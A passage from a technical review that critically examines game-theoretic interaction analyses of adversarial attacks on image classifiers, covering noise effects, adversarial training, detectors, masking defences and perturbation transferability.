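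Adding up the fluctuations of individual interactions also overstates how much the network's output fluctuates. The output for the complete input is the sum of all its Harsanyi interactions. If there are ten variables, and the output for each subset of them has an independent error with variance $s^2$, the variances of the 1,024 interactions add up to $3^{10}s^2$, or $59{,}049s^2$. But the output for the complete input has a variance of only $s^2$, because nearly all the fluctuations cancel in the sum. Large interactions can therefore be extremely unstable while the network's answer, which an attacker needs to change, hardly moves.

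The group would reply that relative size is what matters, since a large fluctuation affects a strong interaction less than a weak one. Qihan Ren and colleagues divided the mean of each interaction by its variance and found that this ratio also falls as the sets of inputs grow. But this ratio depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying every output by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, so the ratio drops to a tenth even though the network is just as reliable.

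In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured stability with a better ratio, the absolute mean divided by the standard deviation, which doesn't depend on scale. They compared only interactions at least 5% as strong as the strongest. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs of image and language networks, using 10 to 12 patches or words as variables. Even so, interactions among larger sets of variables were less stable than those among smaller sets.

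This is the best evidence from the group that large patterns are more sensitive, but it doesn't remove the effect of the alternating sum. For interactions of equal strength, independent errors alone would make this ratio 16 times smaller for a set of ten than for a pair. The 5% threshold may add to this effect, because errors are most likely to lift a nonexistent interaction above it in the largest sets, and such an interaction would be unstable.

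Cheng and colleagues address the objection that larger sets contain more noise. They found that the ratio of the noise's magnitude to that of the patches was about the same for small and large sets. This answers the objection for input noise, but the alternating sum also amplifies errors in the network's output. They also report that small noise in the output can change interactions considerably, and to reduce the problem their method allows each masked output to be corrected by up to 4% of the output's range. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to an additive model with independent output errors of realistic size.

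Noise may also explain why untrained networks contain mostly interactions among medium-sized sets of variables, as Qihan Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. With ten variables, independent errors would produce much the same profile. There are more sets of five than of any other size, but errors grow with the size of the set, so the total strength would peak at sets of six. During training, the networks first lose the medium-sized interactions and keep the small ones, then gradually acquire larger ones.

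None of this applies to the 2021 measurement of attacks. The interaction between two inputs in a given context combines only four outputs, however large the context. Deng and colleagues found that such interactions vary most from one context to another at middle orders, and much less at both ends. A high order in that measure therefore carries no penalty like the factor of $2^k$.

### From noise to attacks

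Qihan Ren and colleagues argued that interactions among many variables are sensitive, but they also had to show that this makes them hard to learn. They treated the network's output as a weighted sum of interactions and looked for the weights that best fit a single target value when the input is noisy. The best weight for each interaction is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, which favours stable interactions. With $\sigma=\tau/10$, a single variable would get about ten times the weight of a set of ten.

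The derivation assumes that different interactions fluctuate independently, because two sets usually have little overlap. That can't be true for large sets, because any two sets that each contain more than half of the variables must share some. With a single target, the network can also use any mixture of interactions. It can't do so if the correct label depends on a large pattern, and the study notes that a Bayesian network would then have to reduce the uncertainty in its weights.

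In the experiments, interactions among large sets of inputs were much weaker in Bayesian networks than in ordinary ones, including ordinary networks built from the average weights of a Bayesian one. This agrees with the theory, but averaging could also contribute, because the researchers computed the Bayesian network's output from the mean probability of ten sampled networks. If the samples' errors are partly independent, averaging reduces them. This would weaken the interactions among large sets most, because the alternating sum amplifies errors most for those sets.

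Only one of the study's experiments involved an attack. On two tabular datasets, Qihan Ren and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with a bound of 0.1 against each Bayesian network and against an ordinary network that used the Bayesian network's average weights. The Bayesian networks were more accurate under attack, with 77.5% compared to 75.2% on census data and 53.5% compared to 50.5% on television news data. These differences are small and come from only two pairs of networks. A network that draws its weights at random can also appear more robust than it is unless the attacker averages over many draws, and Ren and colleagues don't mention averaging in their description of the attack. Even a real advantage might come from the randomness rather than the size of the interactions.

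The study otherwise relies on the 2021 result for the link to attacks. It argues that Harsanyi interactions are the components of the multi-order interactions that attacks disturb. This is correct, but a high-order interaction can consist entirely of effects between a few variables.

Some of the group's findings also suggest that large interactions differ from the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which have to predict labels on new data. Qihan Ren and colleagues measured how similar the average effects of interactions were in training and test data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity fell from 0.80 for single variables to 0.38 for sets of nine on the census data, and from 0.82 to 0.15 on the television data, though part of this fall may again be noise in the measure. The 2024 study of training found that networks begin to acquire larger interactions at about the time the gap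 between training and test loss starts to widen. Both results associate large interactions with overfitting. A pattern that occurs only in the training data may well be fragile, but it can't explain why networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images do well on ordinary ones.

### Fragility without complexity, and the reverse

Two invented models show that complexity and fragility can occur separately. The first is a linear classifier like the one Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, with 1,000 inputs and weights of either 0.1 or −0.1. It gives an image a score of 3, and any positive score means the correct class. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.05 can lower the score by 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5, to −2, which makes the answer wrong.

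In this model, the score has no interactions of either kind, before or after the attack. The damage consists entirely of 1,000 changes of 0.005, one for each input on its own. These changes belong to the single-variable terms that Ren and colleagues leave out.

In the same classifier, moving every input by 0.05 in a random direction would typically shift the score by about 0.16, which is far too little to change the answer. The attack shifts the score about 30 times as far with steps of the same size because it chooses whether each input goes up or down. A feature that looks stable under the Gaussian noise used in the Harsanyi studies may therefore still be easy to attack.

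If the output is the log probability of the correct class, even a linear classifier appears to have interactions between its inputs, and an attack changes them. Suppose there are two classes, a fully masked image scores 0, and each half of the clean image adds 1.5 to the score. The attack lowers each half's contribution by 2.5, to −1.

| Output | Neither half visible | One half visible | Both visible | Interaction |
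|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, clean | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Score, attacked | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Log probability, clean | −0.693 | −0.201 | −0.049 | −0.34 |
| Log probability, attacked | −0.693 | −1.313 | −2.127 | −0.19 |

An analyst who looked only at log probabilities could mistake this change for damage to a joint pattern, even though the classifier just adds up its inputs.

The Go paper describes a related problem in a real network, KataGo, which estimates who is winning a game of Go. The network's log-odds level off once one colour has many more stones than the other, and the paper argues that this levelling-off creates interactions among many stones. These interactions became much weaker when the researchers subtracted a learned correction for each balance of stones, so some of the complexity had come from the scale of the output and not from shapes on the board.

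The second invented model is as complex as a model can be. It divides an image into 100 patches and outputs 1 if every patch has a value above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. In the example image, every patch has the value 0.9, and masking sets a patch to 0. Masking any patch changes the output to 0, so the only nonzero Harsanyi interaction is among all 100 patches. Pairs of patches interact only at order 98, the highest possible.

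An attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower every patch to 0.8, which doesn't change the detector's output, and would need a bound of at least 0.7 to succeed. If the patches had started at 0.25, the same attack with ε = 0.1 would have worked. The attack's success depends on how far the patches are from the threshold, not on how many of them the pattern needs. The detector is fragile to masking, since masking a single patch defeats it, but masking replaces the patch completely, which an attacker limited to small changes cannot do.

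So neither fragility nor complexity implies the other. It is still reasonable to expect complex features to be more fragile in practice, because a pattern that needs all of its parts fails when any one of them fails. If each part had an independent 1% chance of dropping below its threshold, a pattern of three parts would fail about 3% of the time and a pattern of 100 parts about 63% of the time. An attacker can move all the parts at once, so the pattern fails if its weakest part is close enough to its threshold, and a larger pattern is more likely to contain a weak part.

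The strength of this connection depends on the margins that training leaves, which no theorem about interactions determines. The claim that complex features are fragile therefore has to be tested on trained networks. Researchers could attack networks directly instead of adding random noise, and compare small and large patterns that contribute equally to the raw score. They could also measure interactions in a network trained on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images, where the labels match the perturbations rather than what a person sees. If complexity makes features fragile, that network should depend on larger patterns than one trained on the original photographs.

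## Explaining why defences work

If attacks work mainly by disturbing interactions in nearly complete images, a defence could work by making those interactions harder to disturb, or by stopping the network from depending on them. Ren and colleagues use this idea to explain adversarial training, several techniques that hide or simplify part of the image, and a way of detecting adversarial examples.

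### Adversarial training

Their explanation of adversarial training starts from the finding that attacks on adversarially trained networks spread to low and middle orders, while attacks on ordinary networks mostly change the highest ones. To find out why, they checked whether a pair of cells has the same effect on the output in different contexts. Their disentanglement ratio for order $m$ is

$$D^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left[\frac{\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\Delta v(i,j,S)\bigr|}{\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\bigl|\Delta v(i,j,S)\bigr|}\right]$$

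For each pair of inputs, this formula takes the absolute value of the average interaction across contexts and divides it by the average of the interactions' absolute values. The result lies between 0 and 1. The next table gives the result for three invented pairs, each in four contexts.

| Interactions in the four contexts | Size of the average | Average size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
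| 3, −1, 2, −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios than ordinary ones, especially at low orders. Ren and colleagues illustrate what they infer from this with a picture of a peacock in a garden. Their argument combines measurements with steps that they did not test:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| In adversarially trained networks, low-order interactions keep the same sign across contexts more consistently | Measured |
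| Such interactions are evidence for one specific category | Inferred from the ratio |
| High-order interactions are built out of low-order ones | Assumed |
| An attacker therefore can't easily assemble the high-order interactions of a bicycle from the low-order ones of a peacock | Conjectured |
| The attack has to change lower orders instead | The shift is measured, its cause conjectured |

The inference about specific categories is doubtful, because the ratio uses only one category's score. If two patches of fur jointly raise the probability of every breed of dog, whatever else is visible, the ratio is 1 for each breed, even though the patches don't help distinguish the breeds. Testing specificity would require comparing the same pair's interactions across many categories.

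The ratio measures how little a pair's interaction depends on its context. A model that combines its inputs only in pairs has a ratio of 1 at every order. A higher ratio could therefore mean that adversarially trained networks rely less on large patterns, which would fit the interaction account, or that they respond less erratically to masked images. The ratio also weights weak and strong pairs equally, and at order 0 it is 1 for any network because there is only one context.

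The assumption about how high-order interactions arise is only partly right. High-order interactions include the effects of small patterns, but they also include the effects of larger patterns, which the small ones do not determine. In the three-player game, the effect of all three players together could take any value without changing any interaction of order 0. Similarly, an attacker might create evidence for a bicycle through larger patterns without changing the small ones.

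The shift towards lower orders may also simply reflect the larger perturbations needed to fool robust networks. To test the conjecture, one could train a network without adversarial examples, reward it for a high ratio at low orders, and then attack it. If its robust accuracy rose, that would be some evidence that consistent low-order interactions cause robustness rather than merely accompany it.

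### Local or global shape

Ren and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks learn low-order interactions, which usually represent local shapes such as a bird's head, rather than the shape of the whole object. This revises the conclusion of several earlier studies that these networks rely more on the shapes of objects than ordinary networks do.

The order of an interaction is poor evidence for this. Two cells in opposite corners of the image can interact at order 0, and order doesn't distinguish shape from colour or texture. Ren and colleagues show heat maps in which strong low-order interactions look local and simple, but these are a few selected pictures.

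A more direct test is to cut images into tiles and shuffle them, which destroys the global shape but preserves local ones. Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu, who were among those reporting a bias towards shape, did this in 2019. They found that shuffling usually hurt adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones, which favours the older view. Both views could be partly right, because a tile may be larger than the local shapes Ren and colleagues have in mind.

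### Detection by leaving out one pixel

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) detects adversarial examples instead of trying to classify them correctly. It sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how far the probability of the network's chosen category falls. These drops vary more from pixel to pixel in attacked images, so a wide gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles suggests an attack. The full method does the same for neurons in the middle layers and combines the results by logistic regression.

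On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the method detected 96% of PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of natural images. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, it detected only 21% at the same false-positive rate.

Ren and colleagues explain the method by applying the rule for players who join one at a time to the last variable to join:

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) = \bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \sum_{m=0}^{n-2}\mathbb{E}_{j}\bigl[I^{(m)}(i,j)\bigr]$$

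The left side is the leave-one-out score of variable $i$. The right side is its individual effect plus its average interaction at every order. For player 1 in the three-player game, the score is 3 − 0 = 3, which equals 0 + 0.5 + 2.5 on the right side. A variable's contribution in any smaller context leaves out the highest-order interactions, which attacks change most. Ren and colleagues conclude that the leave-one-out score should be the most sensitive to attacks, and that this "proves the effectiveness" of the detector.

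It doesn't prove that, because the detector uses the spread of the scores. If an attack raised every pixel's score by the same amount, the interactions would change but the spread would not. Yang and colleagues also use the probability of whichever category the network chose, while the main evidence about high-order interactions concerns the log probability of the correct category.

A simpler explanation is that many adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two categories. Suppose that masking a pixel shifts a two-class network's log-odds by 0.04. This changes the network's probability by about 0.01 if it is 50% sure, but by only about 0.00004 if it is 99.9% sure. The scores would therefore spread out near the boundary even in a linear classifier. Yang and colleagues suspected something similar, and their results support it. The version that uses only the output layer did poorly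 on adversarial examples that the network classified with high confidence, so they added the middle layers. The interaction account does not explain this failure, since stronger attacks changed high-order interactions more.

The main experiments tested the detector against six existing attacks, none of which was designed to evade it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that every new defence should be tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. An adaptive attack on this detector could lower the spread of the leave-one-out scores while raising the probability of a wrong category.

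AmI, short for "Attacks Meet Interpretability", is another detector, designed for face recognition. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), it strengthens the neurons associated with features that people understand, such as eyes and noses, weakens the rest, and flags the input if the network's answer changes. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reduced its detection rate to 0% with untargeted attacks that did not take the detector into account.

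*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and that, with different settings, it still works against Carlini's attack. But an attacker can adapt to the new settings too. AmI and the leave-one-out detector rely on different signals, so if one fails, that does not mean the other would.

### Recovering the original image

Ren and colleagues also tried to undo attacks. They made adversarial examples on ImageNet with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 and a bound of 16/255, then ran PGD again with the same settings to restore the correct answer. The second run needs the correct label, so the method is useful for studying networks but not as a defence. They call an example recoverable if the result is closer to the original image than the adversarial example was.

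| Network | Training | Distance after the attack | Distance after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 9.72 | 13.57 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 18.69 | 11.45 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 9.56 | 13.40 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 18.34 | 12.68 |
| DenseNet-161 | Ordinary | 9.67 | 13.51 |
| DenseNet-161 | Adversarial | 18.55 | 13.26 |

Recovery moved the image closer to the original in the adversarially trained networks but further from it in the ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues attribute this to low-order interactions, which depend on small contexts and therefore on little of the perturbation. They argue that changes to these interactions are easier to reverse.

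The distances suggest a different explanation. If PGD moved every pixel value up or down at random at each step, the distance would be about 9.6 after ten steps and 13.6 after twenty, almost exactly the figures for the ordinary networks. This assumes that the images have 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1. For most pixels, the direction that raises the loss seems to change haphazardly from one step to the next, and the attack succeeds because of a slight overall tendency. The recovery then moves in a new direction instead of retracing the old one.

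In the adversarially trained networks, the first perturbation is nearly twice as long with the same number of steps, so most pixels must have kept moving the same way. Running PGD in reverse then leads back along much of the same path, as it would for a nearly linear function. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, describe it as common knowledge that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. In an exactly linear classifier, which has no interactions, recovery would be perfect. The result therefore fits the idea that adversarial training weakens interactions, but we can infer little from it about their order.

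### Dropping part of the image

Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor introduced cutout in 2017 to reduce overfitting. It masks a random square of each training image. Ren and colleagues treat cutout as a rough form of dropout, which removes randomly chosen inputs, and prove that dropout mainly removes high-order interactions.

Suppose that dropout at rate $\alpha$ leaves $k = (1-\alpha)n$ of the $n$ cells visible. An interaction of order $m$ needs $m+2$ visible cells, the pair and its context, so no order above $k-2$ can contribute to the output. The other orders lose part of their weight. In the rule that splits the output by order, the weight of order $m$ is proportional to $n-1-m$ for the whole image. After dropout it is proportional to $k-1-m$. Subtracting one from the other gives the average change in the output:

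$$V(n)-V(k) = \alpha\sum_i\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{m=0}^{k-2} I^{(m)}(i,j) + \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{m=k-1}^{n-2}\frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\,I^{(m)}(i,j)$$

In the three-player game, dropping one player lowers the average output from 3 to 1/3. Of this fall of 8/3, 1/3 comes from order 0, which loses half of its contribution, and 7/3 comes from order 1, which loses all of its contribution.

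When 26 of 256 cells are dropped, order 0 loses about 10% of its contribution to the output, order 128 loses about 20%, and orders from 229 upwards lose all of it. In this sense, dropout "removes" high orders. But the highest orders had very little weight before dropout, so for interactions of equal strength, the output loses as much at order 0 as at order 229, and 26 times as much as at order 254. Whether most of the change in the output comes from high orders depends on how strong they are in the particular network.

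The theorem also describes the effect of masking part of an image for a fixed network. Cutout masks images only during training, so all the high-order interactions can return when the network is later given complete images. To show that cutout makes a network rely less on these interactions, an analyst would have to train networks with and without cutout and compare them on complete images.

### The repair experiment

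Ren and colleagues tested the idea by masking adversarial examples at test time. They took ImageNet pictures that a network classified correctly, ran PGD until the classification changed, and checked how often masking restored the correct one. Cutout hid a square half as wide and half as high as the image, or a quarter of its pixels. Dropout replaced scattered pixels with the average of their neighbours.

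| Network | Training | Cutout | Dropout, rate 0.1 | Dropout, rate 0.2 | Dropout, rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 7.12% | 19.62% | 35.55% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 23.92% | 22.46% | 33.78% | 39.18% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 10.63% | 28.53% | 45.53% | 52.33% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 24.27% | 23.23% | 35.23% | 41.54% |
| DenseNet-161 | Ordinary | 11.32% | 27.16% | 46.15% | 56.35% |
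| DenseNet-161 | Adversarial | 35.65% | 24.65% | 39.25% | 45.74% |

They conclude that removing high-order interactions is a more essential defence than cutout. But hiding a quarter of the image removes the same orders whether the hidden pixels are scattered or form a square. If removing those orders explained the repairs, cutout should have repaired between 36% and 44% of the examples for the ordinary ResNet-18, in line with dropout at rates of 0.2 and 0.3, but it repaired 7%.

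The method of filling in the pixels could explain the gap. Replacing scattered pixels with the average of their neighbours blurs the image slightly, which removes part of the perturbation but leaves the picture easy to recognise. Cutout leaves the perturbation intact on three quarters of the image and may hide the object.

In eight of nine comparisons, dropout repaired a smaller share of examples for the adversarially trained network than for the normally trained one. The interaction account predicts this, because attacks on adversarially trained networks depend less on high-order interactions. But Cutout repaired between 2.3 and 3.4 times as many examples for the adversarially trained networks as for the normally trained ones.

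A more basic problem is that the attack stopped at its first success, when the wrong category led by so little that almost any disturbance might reverse the result. Ren and colleagues did not compare dropout with random noise or a small shift of the image, or report how often dropout caused clean images to be misclassified. The 44% repair rate is therefore not a measure of robust accuracy. An attacker who knew about the masks would also keep adjusting the perturbation until it worked under most of them.

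### Attacks that anticipate the masks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) carried out an adaptive attack on ME-Net, a defence that drops random pixels and then rebuilds a low-rank image from the rest. ME-Net therefore combines two of the operations that Ren and colleagues explain. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues mainly studied, the rebuilding step hardly changed the masked image, so their results are close to a direct test of dropping pixels.

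Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the original evaluation on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. The defence had 35% accuracy, or 50% when combined with adversarial training. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at every step, so that the perturbation would work whichever pixels were missing. Accuracy fell to 15%, or 32% with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same architecture, so adding the defence made the network less robust. They think the attack used in training was probably too weak.

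One of their findings supports the use of masks in training. When they removed the masking and rebuilding steps and attacked the classifier alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples. PGD can usually fool an ordinary network on nearly every image. Learning from incomplete images therefore seems to make a network somewhat more robust, but much less than the original evaluation suggested.

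Another defence in the study blends each image with several others and averages the network's outputs. Its designers hoped moving so far from the original image would stop the perturbation from working. They reported about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the same network reached without the defence. They weakened a total of thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested against some kind of adaptive attack.

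These results fit the objection that PGD optimises its perturbations for the whole image, since masking seems to defeat PGD mainly when the attacker has not planned for the masks.

### Cutout during training

Several groups have added cutout to adversarial training to test whether it improves robust accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) tried squares from 2 to 20 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Robust overfitting still occurred at every size, though less with larger squares. With training stopped at the best point, cutout only matched ordinary adversarial training.

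Rebuffi and colleagues likewise found that cutout did not raise the peak. It did help when they averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. Averaging reached 54.44% robust accuracy with only the usual random cropping, and 57.50% with CutMix, which fills the square with part of another image and did best. Rebuffi and colleagues explain the gain by the diversity of the averaged networks, which make different mistakes. Averaging cancels some of these mistakes, provided that robust accuracy does not decline during training. This explanation doesn't involve the order of interactions.

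*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that cutout did improve robustness. But the study measured accuracy at the end of training, so the gain may come from a smaller drop after accuracy peaked. It also used ten-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), cutout did worse than CutMix and than mixup, which blends whole images.

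The advantage may also disappear with enough data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added a million artificial images to CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.30% with cutout and 63.35% with ordinary cropping and flipping. This is the expected result if cutout works by reducing overfitting, but there is no obvious reason for more data to cancel the benefit if cutout works by steering networks away from high-order interactions.

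### Defences that use Shapley values

Other researchers have used cooperative game theory to design defences, mostly without any claim about the order of interactions. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou treated a network's filters, the small pattern detectors in its convolutional layers, as the players and estimated how much each contributes to the network's performance. Removing the 30 most important filters destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. With a different value function, the same method identifies the filters that contribute most to an attack's success, and Ghorbani and Zou proposed removing these as a quick repair. An attacker can then compute a new perturbation for the repaired network, so the repair's value depends on the network's accuracy under that second attack.

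In *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Yiting Chen, Qibing Ren and Junchi Yan treat the frequency components of an image as players in a game. A component's Shapley value is positive if the component helps the classification and negative if it harms it, and the values differ considerably between images. Scoring each component this way is more precise than dividing the spectrum by hand into low and high frequencies. They used the values to guide changes to training images, and reported better robustness on standard image benchmarks.

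## Interactions inside the perturbation and the transfer of attacks between models

A perturbation that reliably fools one network may hardly affect another. Wang and colleagues proposed that interactions between parts of the perturbation explain the difference. The accounts of fragile features and defences rely instead on interactions between parts of the image.

### A game among the parts of a perturbation

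In this game, the value of a set of perturbation parts is the success of an attack that uses only those parts. Two invented perturbations illustrate what an interaction is. Each has two parts, and the attack's success is 0 when neither is present.

| Perturbation | Part 1 alone | Part 2 alone | Both parts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

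Suppose a second network responds to part 1 in the same way but ignores part 2. Both perturbations then score 1 on it, although P has lost four fifths of its strength and Q only half. The interaction is a handicap only when two perturbations are equally strong on the source. If Q's parts scored 2.5 each and 5 together, Q would match P on the source and score 2.5 to P's 1 on the second network.

With $n$ parts, the average over all pairs has a simple form, which Wang and colleagues proved:

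$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\bigr]$$

The first two terms give what part $i$ adds when it joins last, and the other two subtract what it adds when it joins first. The average is therefore positive if parts add more when they join last than when they join first. For a perturbation divided into 256 cells, computing the average takes only 514 runs of the network.

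Because of this simplicity, the average does not show which parts of the perturbation work together, just as the corresponding average for parts of the image does not. It compares the last slope of a masking curve with the first. Here the curve plots the attack's success against the number of parts of the perturbation that are present.

### Which parts carry an attack

In the same group's 2021 study, *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues divided each image into 64 regions and asked how large a perturbation a targeted attack needs when only some regions may change. They added a narrow border that the attacker could always change, since no attack is possible without any pixels to change. A region's Shapley value is its share of the reduction in perturbation size. If the value is high, protecting that region would force the attacker to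 make larger changes elsewhere.

One study compared attacks that minimise the total length of the perturbation with attacks that minimise the largest change to any pixel. The second kind spreads its changes almost evenly over the picture, but on a portrait the important regions were still on the face. Across three networks and four datasets, the two attacks' maps of important regions overlapped more than their maps of pixel changes, with scores of 0.68 to 0.76 compared with 0.47 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

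Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the two attacks rely on similar regions. The scores overstate the agreement, because two unrelated maps would score 0.5 if their values were spread evenly across their range, and about 0.6 if most values lay near the middle. Each score is also an average over only ten images.

The study then grouped neighbouring blocks of pixels that interacted strongly. The groups did not correspond to things a person would recognise. In one portrait, a single group covered the neck, the hair and other patches with no obvious meaning. The groups also differed between ordinary and adversarially trained networks:

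| Share of groups | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly on the object, not the background | 56–69% | 79–90% |
| Mainly lowering the correct category's score | 32–63% | 48–83% |

Both shares rose in every comparison across three ResNets and two datasets. The rise in the first share may only reflect where the perturbations lie, since Wang, Lin and colleagues did not compare that share with the share of the whole perturbation that falls on the object. The rise in the second could matter for transfer, because every competent network gives the correct category a high score that an attacker can lower, but networks differ in which wrong category comes closest.

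### The hypothesis and its correlation test

Cihang Xie and colleagues reported in 2019 that attacks with many small steps usually transfer worse than attacks with a single large one. Wang and colleagues started from this finding and derived, with several approximations, that many-step attacks produce larger average interactions for the same total step length. They attributed both results to overfitting, in which many small steps adjust the parts of the perturbation to one another and to the peculiarities of the source network. They therefore proposed that perturbations with larger interactions transfer worse.

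To test this, they attacked two ResNets and two DenseNets on ImageNet and tried each perturbation on both networks of the other family. They varied how strongly the attack penalised the size of the perturbation while it ran, and stopped every attack when the perturbation reached the same Euclidean length. Settings that produced larger interactions on the source network raised the target network's error margin less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on 50 images and got the same result in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, a preprint that extends the first paper.

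Each point in these correlations is an average over all the test images at one setting, so the correlations don't establish that, for a given image, the perturbation with the smaller interaction transfers better. The settings differ only in the weight and form of the size penalty. Anything else that changes steadily with them, such as the strength of the attack on the source model, would correlate with transfer too.

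In the first paper, Wang and colleagues also measured the average interaction for PGD and for two attacks designed to transfer well. One, the skip gradient method, gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's shortcut connections. The other, the variance-reduced attack, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Source | PGD | Skip gradient | Variance-reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
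| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | −0.012 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.037 | 0.270 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.395 | 0.242 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.308 | 0.137 |

Both attacks have smaller interactions than PGD on every source model and transfer better, as the hypothesis predicts. Comparing the two attacks gives weaker support, since the one with the smaller interaction on the source model had the higher success rate in only 18 of the 26 source-target pairs.

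The pattern can reverse between sources. PGD perturbations from DenseNet-121 had more than twice the average interaction of those from ResNet-34, yet they fooled all seven target networks more often. Raw scores have different scales in different networks, so comparing interactions across sources may be unfair. But if the hypothesis holds only within one source, it can't explain why some networks are better sources than others.

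### Penalising interactions

A correlation is weaker evidence than an intervention, and Wang and colleagues also tried one. They subtracted the average interaction from the attacker's objective, with a weight λ:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\Bigl[L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}(\delta)]\Bigr]$$

They ran 100 steps with a bound of 16/255 on ImageNet. The ensemble attack used ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 as its source models. The table gives some of the success rates.

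| Source | Target | PGD | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | Inception-v4 | 37.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Inception-v3, trained to resist transferred attacks | 9.8% | 29.8% |
| Ensemble | Inception-v4 | 60.5% | 78.0% |
| Ensemble | DenseNet-201 | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| Ensemble | ResNet-152 | 99.9% | 94.1% |

Most of the gains exceed ten percentage points, and they are reproducible. Zhang and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks transferred from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 36.5% to 63.7%, with standard deviations below one percentage point over three runs. Success rates also increased with λ in both papers.

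The declines in the last two rows are consistent with overfitting. ResNet-152 is in the ensemble, so the attack targets it directly and its 99.9% is not evidence of transfer. DenseNet-201 is outside the ensemble but closely resembles a member. The penalty seems to weaken the attack somewhat against the source models and those similar to them, while strengthening it against different networks.

A real attacker would probably succeed less often than these figures suggest. For each image, Wang and colleagues scored the attack at the step that worked best against the target on the other images, and finding that step requires the target's outputs. They did this for every method because some attacks become less effective after peaking partway through. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty helps even without this procedure, raising success against the specially trained Inception-v3 from 9.8%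 to 26.5%.

It is less clear that smaller interactions cause the gain. Even with the simple formula, computing the average exactly at every step would be slow, so the attack approximates it. It draws a random set $B$ of 32 of the 256 cells and calculates

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus B) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

Subtracting this quantity favours perturbations that work both when an eighth of the perturbation is missing and when only an eighth is present. The attack repeats this for 32 random sets at each step, so it averages over 64 partial perturbations and needs about 65 times as many gradient computations as PGD. Other transfer attacks benefit from averaging gradients over altered copies of an image, and the penalty may work for the same reason.

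The two explanations are closely related. If two parts of a perturbation score 4 each and 5 together, their interaction is −3, and removing either part only lowers the score from 5 to 4. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could run an attack that averages over the same partial perturbations without subtracting the success of the whole. If it transferred just as well, the subtraction would be unnecessary.

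The approximation may also explain why perturbations that minimised only the interaction penalty, with no separate term for causing an error, still transferred moderately well. The penalty already rewards fooling the source model with part of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that such perturbations damage the patterns a network uses to recognise the image.

### Twelve methods and one mechanism

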